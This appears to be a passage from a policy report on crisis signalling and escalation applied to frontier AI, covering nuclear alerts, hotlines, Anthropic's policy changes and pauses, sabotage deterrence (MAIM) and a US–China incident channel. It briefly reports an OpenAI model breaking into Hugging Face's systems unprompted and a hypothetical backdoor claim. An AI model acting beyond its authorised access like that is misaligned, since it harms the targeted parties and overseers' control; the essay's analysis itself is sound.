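Developers usually test whether a safeguard reduces the danger that triggered it, but they should also ask what else changes when staff turn it on. For example, a company planning a rapid security upgrade could list everyone who would gain access to the model's weights, every check that engineers might skip and every system that could fail if the upgrade went wrong. It could then change the plan, as McNamara did with the bombers, before anyone has to use it in a hurry.

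The people who carry out the plan should do some of this checking. Leaders in Washington did not know about the improvised launch controls at Malmstrom, and staff at Vandenberg kept to a test schedule that nobody had reconsidered in light of the crisis. Reviewing the written procedures would not have revealed either problem. A rehearsal might reveal such problems if staff can admit to shortcuts without being punished.

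A response that adds some danger may still be worth using. Leaving a serious software flaw open may be worse than risking an outage by fixing it, and releasing a dangerous model would be a poor way to avoid concentrating power. But if two responses give similar protection, the developer should choose the one that is easier to reverse and gives fewer people the ability to cause a disaster.

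## What does a raised level tell rivals?

The Soviet officers who watched Able Archer had to work out what NATO's simulated alert meant, although NATO had not intended it as a message. Leaders have also raised real alert levels so that a rival would notice. The rival then has to decide whether the alert is a warning, a bluff or the first stage of an attack.

### Why a rival might believe a costly act

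Any government can say it is ready to fight, so words alone prove little. A costly signal is an act that convinces a rival because a bluffer would find it too expensive or risky. Suppose winning a dispute is worth 10 units to a determined government and 3 to a bluffing one, and the rival gives way whenever it sees an alert. If the expense and risk of an alert amount to 1 unit, both kinds of government gain by ordering one, so the rival learns nothing from it. If they amount to 5 units, only the determined government gains.

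Some signals cost money as soon as a government sends them, such as keeping bombers in the air, which burns fuel and wears out the aircraft. Others harm the government only if it breaks its word. A leader who makes a public promise, for example, will lose face by abandoning it. Political scientists call making this kind of commitment "tying hands."

Troop mobilisation is a standard example of a costly signal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about its AI, points out that mobilising shows that a country will make sacrifices to get its way and also puts it in a better position to win a war. Because of the second effect, a rival may read the signal as preparation for an attack.

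A raised alert level is more alarming to a rival that already feared an attack. Suppose a government planning an attack would always raise its alert level first, while a government with no such plan would do so one time in ten. A rival that had put the chance of an attack at 1 percent should raise its estimate to about 9 percent when it sees the alert. If it had started at 10 percent, it should now think an attack slightly more likely than not. Leaders usually send these signals during a crisis, when the rival is already frightened.

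### Nixon's secret alert of October 1969

President Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to press its ally North Vietnam for concessions in peace talks. He believed in what he called the "Madman Theory", the idea that a leader who seems willing to use extreme force can win concessions. According to the Arms Control Association's history of nuclear threats, he had planned to escalate the war that autumn but called it off because he feared upheaval at home. Instead, in early October he secretly ordered the Pentagon to raise the readiness of American nuclear forces.

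Strategic Air Command put its bombers on higher alert, aircraft carriers made unusual manoeuvres, and the Navy shadowed Soviet merchant ships on their way to North Vietnam. At the end of the month, nuclear-armed bombers flew 18-hour patrols over northern Alaska. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to jar Soviet leaders without alarming them, so they made no public threat. Most officers who carried out the alert did not know its purpose.

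Soviet leaders did not help with Vietnam. They may have noticed the alert and found it pointless or unconvincing, since the two superpowers were not in a crisis at the time. A bomber patrol over Alaska had no obvious connection to the Vietnam negotiations, and a signal cannot change a rival's policy if the rival does not know how it is expected to respond. Nixon and Kissinger had also greatly overestimated Moscow's influence over North Vietnam, so the alert might have failed even if Soviet leaders had understood it.

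Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, concluded that the operation was ineffective and dangerous, "the worst of all worlds". It is hard to dispute that it was ineffective. No accident occurred, so the danger lay in the risk of one, and the patrols revived a practice that SAC had given up after the Thule crash less than two years before. Nixon accepted that risk to send a message he had deliberately kept faint.

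### The DEFCON 3 alert of October 1973

The 1973 alert took place in a real crisis. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October, and by the 24th Israeli troops had surrounded Egypt's Third Army despite a ceasefire. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Nixon that the Soviet Union might send forces on its own to enforce the ceasefire. American intelligence had also noticed that Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. Late that night Kissinger and other senior officials ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3. Nixon took no part in the decision and, according to the Arms Control Association's account, was drunk.

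The Soviet Union sent no intervention force, and the next day it accepted a United Nations force without troops from either superpower, as the Americans wanted. The alert may not have caused this outcome. The Arms Control Association's history calls Brezhnev's threat a bluff and the American response an overreaction. If Soviet leaders had never intended to send troops, the alert deterred nothing. The United States was also pressing Israel to spare the Third Army, which gave Soviet leaders less reason to intervene.

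The best evidence from the Soviet side comes from *Inside the Kremlin During the Yom Kippur War* (1995), a memoir by Victor Israelyan, a diplomat who attended Politburo meetings during the war. He recalled that the alert surprised the leaders, who could not see how Brezhnev's letter had provoked it. Some proposed mobilising Soviet forces in reply. Brezhnev preferred not to respond and to let the Americans calm down.

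Israelyan wrote two decades later and may have made his colleagues seem more peaceful than they were, but his account suggests that each side misread the other's signal. The Americans treated a diplomatic bluff as preparation for an intervention, and the Soviet leaders saw a warning about the Middle East as a sign that American leaders were nervous. American reporters asked Kissinger whether the alert was meant to distract the public from the Watergate scandal.

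Brezhnev's restraint mattered more to the outcome than the clarity of the American message. If he had accepted the proposal to mobilise, both countries would have been on alert and reacting to each other over an intervention that, by Israelyan's account, nobody in Moscow had decided to launch.

### Russia's alert of February 2022

On 24 February 2022, as he launched the full invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Three days later he publicly ordered Russia's deterrent forces into a "special mode of combat duty". The phrase did not match any alert level foreign analysts knew. The next day his defence minister reported that the command posts of the missile forces, two fleets and the long-range bombers had brought in extra staff. American officials said they had seen no significant change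 in the forces themselves.

The Biden administration did not change American alert levels. On 2 March it also postponed a Minuteman missile test so that Russia would not misread the launch, and it later cancelled the test. These were signals too, and giving up a planned test was a small sacrifice. But they did not make American forces any readier to attack, so Russian commanders had no new danger to respond to.

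The effect of Putin's order is unclear. NATO sent no troops to fight in Ukraine, but President Biden had ruled that out in December 2021, before the invasion. NATO countries supplied more and heavier weapons as the war went on. Fear of nuclear escalation probably made some governments slower to send certain weapons, but any war with Russia would have given them reason for that fear. Nobody can separate the effect of the alert from that of Putin's speeches or Russia's nuclear arsenal.

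The United States had good reason to leave its alert level unchanged. Putin's alert had apparently changed very little, and American missile submarines at sea could retaliate without a higher alert level. Raising the level would have added almost no protection and given the crisis another way to grow. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but that does not prove that ignoring its alert was safe.

In all three cases, the outcome the sender wanted either did not happen or had another plausible cause. Three alerts are too few to show that such signals never work, but they show that a government should have a reason for an alert besides the hope that a rival will understand it.

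### Hotlines and advance notice

Governments have also built ways to explain their actions directly. During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Washington, and he had his final offer read on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline, which opened that August. It began as a pair of teletype machines. Leaders would send written messages in their own languages, which left less room for mistranslation and gave recipients time to think.

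During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the Moscow-Washington hotline to tell the Soviet premier that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the aircraft were joining the war.

The Soviet-American accident agreement of September 1971 set out when each side had to send such messages. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the explosion of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The government whose weapon was involved would try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each would also report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could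 create such a risk. The two governments would use the hotline for urgent messages.

The agreement required advance notice of missile launches only if the missile would travel beyond national territory in the direction of the other country. A second agreement, in 1988, required at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area for every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Such notice lets the other side's radar operators recognise a test without revealing how the missile works.

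These arrangements have limits. A government can lie in a message or ignore one. In 1995 a Norwegian rocket alarmed Russian radar operators because officials had not passed on a notice of the launch. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow to share warning data, but it never opened. China and the United States have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

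### What competitors learn from a declared crossing

A company that declares that its model has crossed a capability threshold warns the public, but it also shows competitors which lines of research are worth funding. Outsiders have more reason to take the warning seriously if the company also delays a product or stops valuable work, because it would be unlikely to give up revenue just for publicity. OpenAI's pause on some internal Astra work in August 2026 is therefore a more credible warning than a "High" rating for a product that goes on sale the same day. But a pause is weak evidence if outsiders cannot check how much work has stopped.

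Foreign governments may also read a company's announcement as a sign of its home country's power. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers repeatedly linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, to American state power. They add that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have won US military contracts worth up to $200 million each. An executive who announces that a model has crossed a threshold, meaning to reassure American customers, might therefore alarm officials in Beijing.

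One answer is for a developer to announce that it has reached a new level but withhold how it got there. Anthropic did something like this in METR's assessment of its research speed, where it redacted evidence that could help other developers move faster. For redactions to its own Risk Reports, Anthropic's policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons, and says that the list is not exhaustive. It does not name the risk of speeding up competitors, but that worry could come under intellectual property or public safety. A reader who sees only a blank passage cannot tell whether the stronger motive was to protect a trade secret, which mainly benefits Anthropic, or to slow a dangerous race, which might benefit everyone.

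The policy places some checks on redactions. Anthropic must disclose each one and aims to give a brief reason. When it seeks a full external review of a Risk Report, it may withhold from the reviewers only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewers then say publicly whether the redactions strike a fair balance. This review is compulsory if the report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the report omits too much for an outside expert to judge its conclusions.

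The 1988 launch notices suggest that rivals should be told enough to understand what has happened, but not enough to copy it. For an AI model, that could mean publishing its estimated capability, the margin of error and the safeguards in force, while keeping the training methods secret.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some company policies adjust safeguards to what competitors do. Anthropic's policy has three such commitments. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its disputed threshold for automated AI research.

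| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed until it can, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can. |
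| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying. |

None of the three commitments requires a delay when competitors are close behind and at least one is careless. That may well be the most likely situation, and also the one where a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the commitments do not cover, but the decision would still be its own.

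In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, but it based this on expectations about future models, so the announcement does not clearly activate the first commitment. Even if those models are imminent, Anthropic would need clear evidence that OpenAI, whose models compete closely with its own, will not soon have such a model too.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

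A simple game shows how such clauses can support restraint or undermine it. Suppose each of two developers gets 4 units if both are careful and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the careful one gets nothing. If *q* is the chance that the other developer will be careful, caution yields 4*q* on average and racing yields 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so caution is better only if *q* is more than two-thirds. A developer that thinks there is a 60 percent chance its competitor will be careful will therefore race, even though both would do better if both were careful.

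A promise to match a careful competitor raises *q*, because each developer knows that the other will respond to its caution with caution. An escape clause makes promising restraint less frightening, since a developer can drop its restraint if others cheat. But these arrangements can fail when developers misjudge one another. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance every three months of wrongly deciding that the other has weakened its safeguards, and that either mistake leads both to drop theirs for good. The chance that the safeguards survive a year is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 percent. If checking their suspicions cut each developer's chance of error to 1 percent, the safeguards would have a 92 percent chance of surviving the year.

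OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment publicly is useful for this reason, although a competitor could more easily correct a mistake if it heard about the suspicion before the adjustment. Anthropic's second commitment has a different weakness. It requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless or secretive company is enough to stop it from applying.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

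Governments can respond more harshly to a rival's progress by sabotaging its AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state has little to gain by racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) if it expects a fearful rival to wreck the project.

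On the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*, covert sabotage might involve tampering with a training run or with a data centre's power and cooling. Open cyberattacks come next, then physical attacks on data centres, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary. At the top, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI. The paper presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) both as a description of how states already have reason to behave and as an arrangement that governments should make more stable.

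Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the case for and against it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and extends the ladder to assassinations of leading researchers, small nuclear strikes and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across the country. He divides the argument into three claims and gives a rough probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true:

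- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these guesses gives about 25 percent. The result would be 15 percent if each were ten points lower and 39 percent if each were ten points higher.

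The first claim depends on whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. Delaney doubts that an early system could disable every Chinese warhead, and China could threaten American cities with the few dozen that might survive. But Chinese leaders would act on their fears and might not want to wait to find out whether deterrence still worked.

Another objection is that AI progress is gradual, with no threshold as distinct as a nuclear explosion, so a leading state could use salami tactics, expanding its projects a little at a time. Delaney replies that an uncertain line can still deter, as when Russian pilots limit their incursions without knowing exactly what would lead a NATO country to fire. Delaney adds that a state can show where its line is by starting with small attacks and leaving time to negotiate.

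The second reply works only if the target understands the attack. A training run that fails because of hidden sabotage may look like an ordinary software fault, in which case the target's engineers will fix it and carry on. To communicate a line, the saboteur has to reveal its role, which makes retaliation more likely. Covert sabotage may delay a project, but it is a poor signal for much the same reason that Nixon's secret alert was.

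The attacks might also fail if the United States put its computers underground or spread training across many sites. Delaney answers that AI computing is currently concentrated and fairly easy to damage, and that moving it would take time in which China could catch up. China could even claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model, and the military might then hesitate to trust the model whether or not the claim was true.

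Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest keeping data centres away from cities so that attacks on them kill fewer people. Delaney adds that supporters of MAIM should not want the very best security at AI companies, because a rival that can see into a project and disrupt it with a cyberattack has less reason to use missiles. Weaker security conflicts with the need to protect model weights from theft. A company would find it very hard to leave an opening for Chinese intelligence that criminals and other states could not use.

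Even a successful Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) arrangement would need a way to check that nobody was building superintelligence in secret. Without one, each side would have a reason to build it first.

### Can a leading state reassure its rivals?

Patell and Guest start from the same fear of preventive attack but ask how the United States could reduce it by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. They call this a strategy of restraint and argue that it would serve American interests, because even a war the United States won could be extremely damaging. They assume only that rivals may fear such an overwhelming advantage, not that AI will produce one.

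They identify two problems that are worse for AI than for most promises between states. First, the balance of power may shift. A public promise binds a government only if the consequences of breaking it would outweigh the gains, and the gains from unchallenged dominance could be enormous. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might by then be too weak to do so. Second, the leaders or their aims may change. Even if Chinese officials fully believed an American president, they could still worry about what the next president would do.

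For these reasons, Patell and Guest also consider actions that would make aggression difficult or impossible, not just harmful to the aggressor. Some would be possible soon, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern a model's behaviour, or changing the rules on who in government may use it and how. Others depend on technology that does not exist yet. A rival would also need a way to verify that the model in use was the restricted one.

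They concede that full reassurance would be very hard if a rival were certain that the United States would gain decisive power alone. Real governments are less certain, which makes the task easier, and even partial reassurance may be worth having. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders see a 60 percent chance that such power is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80 percent chance that it would use it to destroy their government. Together these imply a danger of about 34 percent. If they would risk a preventive war at 30 percent, persuading them to lower the last figure to 65 percent would reduce the danger to about 27 percent and could prevent the war.

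As a signal to rivals, restraint is less likely than an alert or an act of sabotage to look like preparation for an attack, because a government that limits what its own models can do gives up some of its power to attack.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have taken a smaller step towards preventing a misunderstanding. On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two governments held their first dialogue on AI during the same round of trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

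Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and their governments announced that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and continue the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes both statements. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November 2026". The American statement also uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

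Bessent described the purpose in more detail on 10 November. He said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Soviet-American arrangements were much more specific:

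| | Hotline and 1971 agreement | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| What calls for a message | Unexplained nuclear incidents, unidentified objects on warning systems, interference with those systems and some missile launches | "Incidents", which Bessent describes as serious ones involving a country's own models |
| When to send it | Immediately, or in advance for a launch | Promptly, according to Bessent, with no public deadline |
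| How to send it | Over a dedicated link between the two capitals | Over a direct channel, with no public details of who runs it |
| What else the sender must do | Try to make its own weapon harmless or destroy it | Nothing stated publicly |

The channel could be valuable even if it covers only a few kinds of incident. If an American model broke into a Chinese company's computers without being told to, as an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the break-in might look like an attack by the US government. The US could quickly send a message explaining what had happened. But a government that had ordered a cyberattack could send the same message as an excuse. To be believed, the sender might have to shut down the model and share records of what it did, which would be embarrassing and could reveal secrets. Neither government has said publicly that it would do this.

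The public descriptions also cover incidents, not capability thresholds. If a Chinese or American company found that its model had crossed a dangerous threshold without causing any harm, nothing announced so far would require its government to tell the other government. The dialogue would be the more natural place to discuss that.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged more communication about AI's security risks and human control of the technology, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's report does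 not mention a specific agreement on military decisions. In the same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

Neither account mentions the incident channel or a separate session of the dialogue. As of early December 2026, there is no public report that the channel is working or that the dialogue held its November session. Officials could have met privately or counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

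## Will the response be carried out, and how does it end?

Even when everyone understands an alert or a pledge, the people responsible may find it too damaging to act when the time comes. If they do act, they may find no good moment to stop. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is the main AI example of the first problem. The best example of the second is the American terror alert scale, which never fell to either of its two lowest levels in nine years.

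### Why people doubt a promise

In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, but keeping that promise might bring a Soviet attack on American cities. De Gaulle doubted that any American president would accept that risk, and France went on building its own nuclear force.

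A threat or promise is credible if others expect its maker to carry it out. One way to make it credible is to remove the chance to back out. Schelling's example was the American garrison in West Berlin, which was far too small to hold the city. It was there to ensure that a Soviet attack would kill American soldiers, after which a president could hardly stay out of the war.

A promise to pause AI development becomes harder to keep as a company grows. Suppose a pause would lose a developer $50 million, while breaking its promise would do $200 million of damage to its reputation. The developer would keep its promise. If the same pause would lose it $2 billion three years later, it would probably break the promise unless the damage to its reputation had grown as much. Outsiders can foresee this and may doubt the promise from the start. A law could make breaking the promise more expensive, and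 an agreement that competitors pause too would reduce the developer's losses from pausing, because nobody would fall behind.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

According to GovAI, Anthropic pledged to pause development and release if its safeguards could not keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low. When it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, Anthropic said it had hoped the original policy would force it to develop safeguards in time and encourage competitors to do the same. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected that some later safeguards would be impossible without their help.

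By Anthropic's own account, the first two hopes largely came true. The policy pushed the company to build better filters against weapons requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds did not create the consensus Anthropic wanted, partly because its tests left it in a "zone of ambiguity", and a company that is unsure about its own model has little chance of persuading a competitor to stop. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

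Anthropic's two further reasons were that the political climate had turned against regulation and that the strongest safeguards were too hard for one company to put in place. It cited RAND's finding that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

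The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so might oblige it to stop. GovAI reports this as one of the company's justifications for the change. The argument is serious, because a promise that discourages honest measurement can leave the public less informed than no promise at all. It also supports having someone else do the measuring, which would have let Anthropic keep the pledge with much less incentive to hide a crossing.

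Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept the company's existing safeguards but turned some of its stricter promises, such as security good enough to stop state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to promise strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors were careless, whereas it now promises less and will do more if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

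### Was it a broken promise?

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, charges that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

The main reply is that the pledge was always conditional. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, broadened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make a substantial effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

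GovAI accepts that these clauses made the pledge conditional, but says Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and did not correct people who thought so. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. The clauses are therefore a weak defence against the charge that Anthropic misled people. Anthropic also rewrote the policy instead of using the clauses, so it did not have to show that a particular competitor had met the conditions.

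GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for a company that could not put adequate safeguards in place. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and invoke the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and publish more about the risks. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

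They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a powerful warning to governments, more so than a published report that admits to high risk while defending a release. They worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argued that if Anthropic really believed only collective action could solve the problem, it should be pressing harder for regulation.

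### The pause of November 2026

The new policy faced a test in November 2026, when Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company had given investors little reason to expect a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did, but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic had also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

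On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced steps that went further. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches. It did so because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also delayed full use of one frontier model by its own staff while it improved its monitoring and controls.

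Separately, Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

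Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, staff will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. In recent months the company had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others.

In the release pause, Anthropic held back models because its safeguards were not good enough, which resembles what the abandoned pledge would have required. This is evidence that the company will sometimes pause without having promised to. But the pause mainly protects against misuse by customers, whereas the research threshold concerns what models do inside the company. The 14-day wait and the limits on internal use address the risk from internal models more directly.

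Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have thought the delay would lose the company little, which would make it a weak signal of resolve. But the price may instead have risen because of rumours, spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

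Forecasters at the AI Futures Project tried to estimate how long such measures would delay AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median delay for two milestones: an AI that can do all AI research as well as the best people, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
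|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week training delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the later run with better methods and recover most of the lost time. A waiting period causes a longer setback because researchers always have to work with an older assistant. All these figures are uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

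### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also outlines a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

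The law would also bar a company from using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models until a waiting period had passed. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors, generation after generation, without people understanding or intervening.

Amodei considered slowing AI development more generally, either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or by blocking models that reach certain capabilities before safety has improved to match. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for developing better safeguards. That option is close to an if-then commitment that a government enforces.

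A law requiring competitors to wait too would address the weakness of a promise made by one company. If the leading company is three months ahead and it alone waits 60 to 90 days, it could lose most or all of its lead. If its competitors also wait, their order need not change. This works only among companies the law covers, which would not include a Chinese developer.

It would not make the technical judgements easier. An agency deciding whether a risk was unacceptable would face the same ambiguous tests that troubled Anthropic. Someone would also have to define "significantly greater". Like Schelling's child wading into the water, a company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger the wait.

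As of early December 2026, the proposal is an outline with no legal force. Most of the other measures depend on Anthropic's continued willingness to follow them:

| Measure | Whom it binds | What could end or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in general release | Anthropic, by its own decision | Its judgement that the classifiers are good enough |
| Delay in pretraining | Anthropic, by its own decision | The company's review of its progress in January |
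| 14-day wait | Anthropic, as an experiment | The end of the 14 days, or a change of company policy |
| Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic, by a public commitment | A change of company policy |
| Published safety framework | Large developers, under California law | A revision by the developer, which must publish it with reasons within 30 days |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Nobody, unless Congress passes a law | An agency could lengthen it |

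Even under California's law, a developer writes its own framework and can weaken it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time.

### Too little, or too convenient?

Lifland welcomed the longer waiting period but thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would have to slow down together. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and would negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

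Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But he does not say what evidence would change its mind, so the most important if-then commitment has no stated trigger.

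Other critics doubt Anthropic itself. Nolan reports that days before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters for a ban on recursive self-improvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the standard that Anthropic wants competitors to match "woefully inadequate", though it supports much of the proposed law.

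The opposite complaint is that the law would suit the companies asking for it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, and that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large companies can afford audits and lawyers that a new competitor cannot, and they may help choose the standards. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks had argued in September that the threat of lawsuits over harmful products, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline AI companies.

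Amodei's proposal partly addresses this concern. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that obeying the law should not shield companies from lawsuits and that states should remain free to pass stronger rules in most areas. A company trying to avoid burdens would probably ask for the opposite. The waiting period would also most burden the company with the most capable model. The power to license testers and block releases is easier to abuse, and the outline is not yet detailed enough to show how well it would prevent abuse.

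Lawsuits alone are a poor substitute because they compensate people after a harm, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Sacks made a better point when he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Anthropic has now shown that it can do some of this alone, which weakens the claim that slowing down requires a law.

### Coming down after Cuba and in 1991

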